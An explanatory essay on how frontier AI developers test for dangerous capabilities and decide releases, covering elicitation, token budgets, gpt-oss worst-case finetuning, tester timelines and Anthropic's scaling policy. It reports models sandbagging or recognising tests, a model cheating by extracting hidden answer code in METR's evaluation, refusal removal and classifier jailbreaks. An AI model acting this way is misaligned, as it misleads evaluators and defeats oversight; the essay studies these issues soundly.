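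A good rule-out test targets a skill that an attacker could not do without. If the model lacks that skill even after thorough elicitation, it cannot give the help that the threshold describes. Having the skill does not show that the model can give that help, because the attacker may still lack several other skills. Anthropic applied the same logic to AI research. It considered a model unable to replace an entry-level researcher as long as the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Doing those tasks would not show that a model had reached the threshold, but Anthropic would then have to start testing for the threshold itself.

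Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities. They give it a test that 95% of dangerous models would pass. The test covers only one of the skills an attacker needs, so 60% of harmless models would pass it too. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 20% to about 3%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 28%.

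The reassuring result depends on good elicitation. If testers did so little to bring out the models' abilities that only 70% of dangerous models passed, and nothing else changed, a model that failed would have about a 16% chance of being dangerous.

Even a positive result in an uplift study is not conclusive. In a trial of Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those without. But Anthropic had decided beforehand that a significant difference would not be enough, and that at least some participants would have to succeed fully. The graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to work, so the result did not meet that standard.

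Studies of beginners show that AI can help much less with a real task than with a proxy for it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners' average accuracy on questions answered on a computer rose from about 5% to more than 17% when they used AI models, and from 5.1% to 27.7% on a virology test. Yet in the laboratory trial, where beginners had to do the work by hand, slightly fewer people finished the core tasks with AI than without it.

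These studies used different tasks and models, so the measured drop is imprecise, but the laboratory trial offers some explanations. Hong and colleagues found that participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but chose the right ones at about the same rate. The AI group got usable instructions for growing cells, and 68.8% of them succeeded at that task, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. They had more trouble with a task that required the models to analyse genetic sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

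The laboratory trial was also a proxy, because participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions, while Anthropic's threshold covers individuals and groups and allows up to a year. With more time or teamwork, participants who progressed faster might have finished the work. The trial is strong evidence that scores on written tests can exaggerate what beginners will achieve, but it could not by itself show that a model falls below Anthropic's threshold.

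A comprehensive assessment also has to convert an uplift figure into an estimate of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical 5x uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Anthropic was unsure how its own uplift results would translate to the real world, and relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates.

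### From a fixed list of tests to an overall argument

Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on evaluations that the company specified in advance and its board of directors approved. In October 2024 the company replaced them with an "affirmative case", an argument, based on all the available evidence, that a model is far enough from each threshold. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the new approach as inspired by safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power have long used them.

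Anthropic said it made the change because a fixed list could miss new risks or lead to alarms well before a model was dangerous, and because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In its review of the policy's first year, the company reported that testers had already replaced some placeholder autonomy tasks with ones it believed were stronger, although on one reading of the rules they should have changed the policy first.

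Anthropic weighed the evidence on the Claude 4 models as a whole and reached different conclusions than fixed rules would have. It was stricter with Opus 4 than a rule that cleared every model with an uplift ratio of 2.8x or less, which Opus 4 would have passed. It was more lenient with Sonnet 4, which would have failed a rule that required every test result to fall below its cut-off. Neither rule would have been obviously better than Anthropic's approach.

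The drawback is that a developer can revise its own standards. In a trial for a higher weapons threshold, Anthropic had people with PhD-level expertise use a model to write a protocol for making a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Fewer failures meant a more capable model. Anthropic originally planned to treat an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. In the system card for Opus 4.6, it lowered this figure to 1.8, saying this better reflected the obstacles people would face in a real laboratory. The change made no difference for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures. But users of the next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 4.3, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's system card, which would have triggered the old warning sign but not the new one.

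Anthropic's reason for the change is plausible, since a protocol with several critical failures would probably not work. It also published the new cut-off before the Mythos Preview result. But outsiders can't independently check whether 1.8 is the right cut-off. Comparing models is also hard because the trial conditions kept changing. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than users of the newer Opus 4.6, but they had four days for the task instead of three.

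Anthropic has since moved further away from fixed tests. In the Mythos Preview system card, its first under the rewritten policy, it put less emphasis on whether each test rules a threshold in or out and more on its overall assessment of risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The policy instead recommends that developers make strong arguments for safety, but acknowledges that they may disagree widely about what a good risk assessment looks like. In the long term, Anthropic would prefer that third parties decide whether the arguments are adequate.

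## How effort, time and the version tested change the result

When a model fails a dangerous-capability test, testers learn only that it failed under the conditions they set. The same model might have passed with a better prompt, another tool or a few more attempts. Elicitation therefore affects both tiers of testing, but it is most likely to fall short in the preliminary assessment, where testers have the least time for it.

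AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques for drawing out a model's capabilities. Testers can prompt a model to plan or to break a task into parts, connect it to the internet or a command line, or have it write several answers and keep the best. They can also put it in a scaffold that makes it check and revise its work, or have several copies criticise one another. According to AISI, such techniques can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Anthropic's trigger for a comprehensive assessment was a 4x increase in effective compute. If testers put much more effort into these techniques on the old model than on the new one, that difference alone could hide an advance well above the trigger.

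A score is normally a lower bound on the model's ability. In a quick test with standard prompts and few attempts, the model's true limit may be far above its score. But a model that finds leaked answers or exploits a fault in the test can score above its true ability. Models may also recognise that they are being tested or underperform on purpose, and more attempts would not necessarily reveal this.

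### What repeated attempts add

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 89%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

A tester who ran the task once would probably record a failure. An attacker who could afford ten attempts would probably succeed.

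The same calculation does not work for an average score across a set of tasks. A model that scores 20% might have a 20% chance of solving each task, in which case ten attempts would raise its score to 89%. Or it might always solve the same fifth of the tasks and never the rest, in which case its score would stay at 20%. If it had a 40% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the others, ten attempts would raise its score to about 50%. Testers can tell these cases apart only by repeating each task several times.

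Extra attempts help attackers most when they can tell which attempt worked. This is usually possible when breaking into a computer, but often not when planning laboratory work.

### What more computing time adds

Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens. A model working through a long task with tools can use millions of them, so testers usually cap the number to keep costs down. The cap made little difference for many older models because they tended to get stuck early.

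In March 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular reported that this was changing. Each had run some of its private cyber tasks with much larger budgets than usual, on models released before and during November 2025. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of its tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold.

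AISI's attempts cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60, so an attacker would not need to be rich to use budgets of this size. But testing is expensive because testers have to repeat many tasks many times.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether the effect extends beyond cyber security. The researchers, most of them at AISI, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI five sets of difficult tasks. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in each run it could submit an answer, revise it and submit again. In half the runs, the researchers told the model whether its answer was right. On most of the tests, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. The table shows how much the average score rose when the models could exceed the budget that testers typically use.

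| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
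| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are uncertain by 10 or 11 points either way, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests are small partly because their typical budgets were already generous. In a summary of this and related work, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these tests by about 25%, which a quick test capped at 1 million would have missed. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the typical budget.

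Feedback made a large difference on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model revise and resubmit its answers raised its score by 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it was not. This may be one reason extra computing time helps so much in cyber security, where a model can try an attack and see whether it works.

Small token budgets understate a model's ability most on long tasks. AISI found that models need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most like a real attack. No model completed AISI's simulated 32-step network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates the longest cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. For the best models, this length rose from roughly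 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

A preliminary assessment that gives the old and new models the same small token budget can still understate the new model's lead, because newer models tend to make better use of extra tokens. Suppose the old model scores 40 with a small budget and 45 with a large one, while the new model scores 44 and 60. The new model leads by 4 points with the small budget and by 15 with the large one. If 6 points correspond to one doubling of training compute, as in the earlier invented example, the first lead corresponds to about 1.6x in effective compute and the second to about 5.7x. Only the second would trigger a comprehensive assessment. The number of points per doubling would probably differ between the two budgets, but the small budget would still understate the lead.

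More effort does not always improve a model's results. METR had long tested models in fairly simple scaffolds, and some people suspected that commercial coding tools would improve the models' performance. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in about half (50.7%) of resamples of the results, and Codex did so in 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its preliminary result. One likely reason the tools did not do better is that people normally check on them as they work. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was there to reply.

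METR's comparison covered two models and mostly software tasks, so it does not contradict AISI's cyber results. But it shows that results obtained with simple tools are not necessarily far below the best a model can do.

Testers can plot success against token budget. If the line is still rising at the cap, the model could probably do better with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they looked at were still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's short cyber challenges. Irregular suggests also tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This should fall at first as the budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI is trying to forecast large-budget results from runs with smaller budgets. Such forecasts would be especially useful for preliminary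 assessments.

### Training a model to do its worst

Prompts, tools and larger budgets don't change the model itself, but an attacker who has the model's files can also train it further. Attackers would normally have to steal the files, but anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could before the release. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained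 it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with planted errors for it to find. For cyber security, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

The biology scores rose substantially. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained one beat the rough expert baseline of 20%. But the retrained model fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols, even though its training targeted that skill. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and giving the model a browser.

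Neither of these helped much in cyber security. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Scores on the hardest challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and the model could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried other kinds of training and ways of choosing among several answers, but none added more than four percentage points.

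The model would need an estimated 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses might be able to make that many attempts in private, but on a live system so many failures would risk alerting the defenders.

Overall, the retrained model still performed below OpenAI's o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High, OpenAI's threshold for abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI then released the original models.

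This was a much more serious attempt to find a model's limit than a quick test, but its results are still a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their scaffolds were simple, and that an attacker might restore some of the dangerous knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. For ordinary testing, the most useful finding is probably that so much depended on removing refusals, which is much easier than assembling specialist training data.

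### When rough testing is good enough

Weak elicitation does not always lead to a wrong decision. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, but said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. It had disclosed the gaps in its internal report on the model's capabilities and begun to track them systematically.

Anthropic's official wording suggests that testers had missed little, but an Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy later wrote in an online discussion that the under-elicitation had been significant. The employee argued that the models were still so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken them across.

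The employee's argument is stronger. Suppose the cut-off on a test is 50%, and testers believe better elicitation could add at most 20 points. A model that scores 15% could then reach at most 35%, so a rough test is enough to clear it. A model that scores 35% might reach 55%, so it needs more thorough testing.

This is a good reason to have a quick first tier, but it depends on the 20-point estimate. Testers can get such an estimate only by doing thorough elicitation on some model, probably an earlier one. If newer models gain more from the same effort, as AISI found with extra computing time, the estimate will be too low. The argument also weakens as models approach the thresholds.

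### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing. GPT-4 was tested for six months, but people testing the new o3 had only days (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). The report drew on eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside (TechBriefly, *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns*, 2025). One tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

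The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had finetuned only older, less capable models on specialist data for its more demanding misuse tests. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required finetuning tests, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. Four months later it published the gpt-oss experiment, which was a test of this kind, but on a model that outsiders would be able to finetune anyway.

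OpenAI's reply is only partly convincing. Automation saves time on tests that already exist, but people still have to design new tests and investigate surprising results. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* repeats a claim from the same report that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into testing. However, some o3 testers had more than a few days. METR's work on o3 and a smaller model took 15 days by OpenAI's count and three weeks by METR's own.

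These two figures come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled from system cards and testers' reports with the help of AI and partly checked by hand. The table gives some of its entries for recent models.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
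| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many developers do not disclose these periods, so the ones in the table may not be typical. All of them are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most tests.

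In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also find that outside testers get access for days rather than weeks. They argue that with more time, testers could design tests for the particular model, fix faults and run the tests again. But longer access takes up the developer's staff time and can interfere with its release schedule.

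A tester given access shortly before release may not have time to produce a formal assessment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, first received a version of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, twelve days before the release. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

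Some developers say they have allowed more time. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* listed the longest continuous access each company had given an outside tester: two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five at Google DeepMind and more than five at xAI. Google DeepMind and xAI did not name their testers, which makes their answers hard to check.

Outside testers also need a version of the model whose refusals and filters do not hide what it can do. OpenAI and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that they had given some testers a version without refusal training. Google DeepMind had switched off the safety filters on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but testers could not examine the model's internal workings.

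Evaluators with good access to a model may still not get a usable result. METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, as well as a version without guardrails and the model's unedited written reasoning. METR set out to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

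The result depended on how METR treated the cheating. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, it got 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

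METR therefore had to rely partly on the developer it was assessing. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's published account. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Earlier in 2026, METR had tried an assessment not tied to one model's release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it spent four weeks examining the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such a review can take longer because no launch depends on it, but it cannot replace tests of a particular new model.

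### Testing a version that nobody will use

Slow tests often have to begin before a model is finished, so testers work on an earlier checkpoint. If developers then train the model further, the results may not describe the version they release. A former OpenAI employee called this bad practice in the Financial Times report. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models.

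Two checkpoints of the same model can differ in important ways. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. Anyone who had only the older checkpoint's results would have underestimated what the model could do.

The simplest solution is to test the final version. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had released the same version of Grok 4 that went through its last round of safety tests. OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5 both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch. But the final version exists only shortly before release, when there is little time for slow tests. If those tests lead the developer to retrain the model, the retrained version is itself untested.

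Developers therefore often run the slow tests early and use quick ones to check that little has changed since, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. The gpt-oss experiment also used a near-final checkpoint. Wallace and colleagues describe it as similar in capability to the released model but warn that its scores are not exactly comparable with the published ones. This approach works well if the quick tests cover the same abilities as the slow ones and their scores are not already so close to the maximum that an improvement wouldn't show.

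Anthropic's other precaution is to report the highest score that any checkpoint achieved. This helps when training has made a model worse at some dangerous task, but it cannot reveal an ability that appeared only after the last round of tests. To allow for such an ability, a developer has to leave a margin below the threshold or test again before release.

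## From test results to a release decision

After a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic's leaders had to decide whether to release the model and under which safeguards. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could release a model if it met either of two conditions:

- Anthropic had shown that the model was far enough below every capability threshold for the ASL-2 safeguards to be appropriate.
- The required stronger safeguards were in place, and Anthropic had shown that the model was far enough below the next set of thresholds.

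As a formula in words:

> Release if (shown to be below the threshold) or (required safeguards in place and shown to be below the next threshold).

Both halves depend on what Anthropic could show, because nobody knows a model's true abilities exactly.

| Shown to be below the first threshold? | ASL-3 safeguards approved? | Shown to be below the next threshold? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Release under ASL-2 |
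| No | Yes | Yes | Release under ASL-3 |
| No | No | Yes | No release until these safeguards, or equivalent ones, are ready |
| No | Yes | No | No release under ASL-3 |

The second condition includes the next threshold because ASL-3 security measures are meant to stop criminals, terrorist groups and most other attackers, but not state programmes that single out Anthropic. Anthropic considered this gap acceptable because further testing should confirm that the model would add little to what such states can already do. If testing could not confirm this, the model would need ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet described in detail.

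The required safeguards also depended on the threshold. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic needed the ASL-3 protections against both misuse and theft. For a model that could replace an entry-level researcher, it needed the protections against theft but not those against misuse, and it also had to make a written case that it had acceptably reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals.

### The burden of proof

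If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the policy that there might be a "substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but it cannot rule out that they have crossed it.

The opposite default would be to keep the ordinary safeguards until someone proves that the model is dangerous. The two defaults lead to different decisions only when the evidence is unclear, and the better one then depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

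Suppose stronger safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit, whether or not the model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without them would cause an expected loss of 100 units, of which the safeguards would prevent 80. If the chance that the model is dangerous is p, the safeguards prevent a loss of 80p units on average, so they are worth using whenever p is above 1/80, or 1.25%. At p = 30%, a developer that released the model without safeguards while waiting for proof of danger would lose 23 more units on average than one that released it with them.

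The numbers are invented, but the potential losses from biological weapons are very large. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, contrasting terrorist attacks that might kill 10 or 100 people with COVID, which killed millions.

The safeguards also have drawbacks. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 security standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. To prevent misuse, it relies mainly on classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the extra computing power they need as moderate, but they sometimes block legitimate work. In one experiment in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), retraining a classifier to stop new attacks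 raised its false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

This problem persisted in 2026. The biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked many harmless requests, and a less capable model answered them instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes how the company retrained the classifier to block far fewer of them.

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that it had implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but warned that this might not hold at higher levels. If the safeguards in the example cost 40 units instead of 1, they would be worth having only if p were above 50%. The case for precaution is therefore much stronger for ASL-3 than for a standard that would stop a company from operating.

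Anthropic's default also gives a developer a better reason to test, because missing evidence leads to stronger safeguards. Under the opposite default, a company could avoid expensive safeguards by not looking hard for danger. The incentive works only if the people judging the evidence can recognise a weak test.

### Who decides and who is only informed

The evidence on a model's abilities goes into a Capability Report. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote this report. A separate internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, reviewed and criticised it. Both documents then went to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Kaplan, who had held the post since October 2024. Amodei and Kaplan made the final decision.

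If staff could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, they had to prepare a Safeguards Report for each required standard, describing the protections and arguing that they were good enough. The same two people judged this report. After approving the ASL-3 safeguards, they had to review and re-approve them at least once a year.

| Person or body | Role in the decision |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's testing and safeguards staff | Write the reports and recommend what to do |
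| Internal reviewers | Criticise the reports |
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide whether the evidence is sufficient and settle any release issues |
| Board of Directors | Receives the decision, the reports and the feedback before release |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receives the same material before release |
| Outside experts | Give feedback, mainly to improve future assessments, but probably before the decision in high-stakes cases |
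| US government | Receives notice if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body that Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable, partly by appointing some of its directors. Under the policy, the company had to tell the Board and the Trust about a decision to release before acting on it, which gave them a chance to object, but it did not need their approval. The Opus 4 system card is less clear. It describes the process as "overseen by" the officer, the chief executive, the Board and the Trust, which could suggest that all four shared the decision.

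The formal powers of the Board and the Trust concerned the policy itself. The Board had to approve any change to it, after consulting the Trust. A board can also replace a chief executive, but that is a drastic way to stop one release.

### When the safeguards are not ready

If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before Anthropic had finished building them, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that were quicker or simpler but gave the same level of assurance. For example, Anthropic could block certain answers, use a weaker model for one subject or make its monitoring more sensitive. It could also keep the model's files on an isolated network to prevent theft. The two leaders had to share their plan with the Board and the Trust, but the policy set no deadline for replacing interim measures with the full standard.

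If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. It could bring the model back after meeting the ASL-3 standard for preventing misuse. If it could not protect the model against theft, it had to delete the model's files. Anthropic expected to need such steps rarely.

The policy could also require Anthropic to pause training. If a model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic did not yet have, the company could not train another model of equal or greater capability. It had to track the new model's effective compute during pretraining and pause once it reached the earlier model's level. Training could resume when the security standard was in place, even if the protections against misuse were not, since customers cannot misuse an unreleased model.

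Under another footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would add little to the total risk in that situation. This reasoning is sound if one company has made the risk unavoidable, but several companies could each use it to justify weaker safeguards.

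### The release of Claude Opus 4

Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3, after months of preparation. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the weapons threshold to be released under ASL-2, but had improved on some biological tests. Anthropic then decided to give its next frontier model the stronger protections even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start learning how to improve them.

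In the comprehensive assessment, Opus 4 came close to the cut-off in the uplift study, and several outside red-teamers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any other model they had tested. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic did not claim to know the model was risky, only that it was close enough that "we can't rule it out".

To show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, Anthropic had to rule out that the model could substantially help expert teams, such as those in state weapons programmes. One specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days questioning versions of the model without refusal training. The specialist found that the model provided some uplift in at least one area, but judged it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7.

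Anthropic also used six computational biology tasks. On four, every model it tested scored clearly below the level that would cause concern. On the other two, many answers exceeded the lower limit, although Anthropic found that models could score highly on some tasks by looking up published results. For AI research, every researcher in an internal survey agreed that Opus 4 could not do the work of an entry-level colleague.

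This was less evidence than Anthropic had gathered on beginners. An expert can often correct a model's mistakes, so errors that would have stopped beginners do not prove that the model was useless to a state programme. The strongest evidence is the model's similarity to Sonnet 3.7, but this depends on the earlier assessment being right.

The policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic interpreted this as requiring it to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledged that others could read the standard more strictly, for example as requiring protection against every route, but considered the burden of that disproportionate.

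Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any question in a dangerous field. It had challenged the public to get past earlier classifiers built to block questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got an answer to the first of eight questions, only four got answers to all eight, and they took about 50 hours on average. The classifiers protecting Opus 4 were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests, so they might have been easier to get past. At first they covered only biological weapons, though the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

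Anthropic expected that a highly effective universal jailbreak against its protections would be publicly available no more than one day in every five to ten. It argued that an attacker would need help over weeks or months, while Anthropic could usually fix a weakness within days. This argument is reasonable for attackers who need that much help, but Anthropic admitted that its protection was weaker against someone who needed only a little advice.

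About a week before the release, Anthropic also narrowed its security standard. According to its policy log, the standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have lasting access to systems that handle the model's files or can request temporary access. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier to meet just before the company first had to meet it.

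Anthropic said the ASL-3 decision was provisional and that it might return to ASL-2 if further testing justified it. The question was still unsettled in February 2026. Anthropic wrote then that its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that these results did not prove the risk was high either. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found the same problem with public multiple-choice tests. Models had quickly approached perfect scores on most of them.

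The eight-week laboratory trial offers some evidence on whether the precaution was necessary. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI models of mid-2025 made beginners about 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. The whole range is below the 2.8-fold uplift that Anthropic had accepted in its own study, so Opus 4 may well have been below the threshold. But Anthropic did not have these results in May 2025, and ASL-3 was a sensible choice given what it knew then.

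Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. But it took this precaution because the evidence was unclear, so the decision did not persuade many people that the danger was real.

### Can a company judge its own case?

Anthropic writes the policy, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and decides whether it has complied. Perrigo points out that breaking the policy carries no outside penalty except possible damage to the company's reputation. The people who settled any ambiguity in the policy and decided whether to release Opus 4 had a strong commercial reason to release it, because Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year at the time.

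When Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with an overall judgment in October 2024, one critic objected that the decision now rested with a chief executive who had every incentive to release. A defender replied that the chief executive could only approve or reject a case staff had already made, which added a veto. The process normally works this way, but the policy gives the chief executive and one other leader the "ultimate determination" and does not explicitly require them to follow a negative recommendation from staff.

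Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticized Anthropic for releasing Opus 4 without first defining ASL-4. In 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4, including the test results that would serve as warning signs, before it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and the company pointed out that its current version defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the detailed warning signs were still missing.

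Obsolete was right that Anthropic had weakened the promise. Its word "quietly" is only partly fair, because Anthropic had published a marked-up copy showing the change but did not highlight it in the main version history. Obsolete also questioned the Trust's independence. The Trust was due to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors.

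Anthropic's main answer to such criticism is that it publishes its reasoning. The reports on Opus 4 contain enough detail for outsiders to find weaknesses, such as an upper cut-off that the uplift study could never have reached. Few companies publish this much detail. But Anthropic removed sensitive material from the Safeguards Report, including the details of its threat models, so outsiders cannot check whether it chose the right threats to model.

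AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually fail to explain why strong test results would indicate safety. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent reports with a proposed reporting standard and calls for more openness where reporting is still limited.

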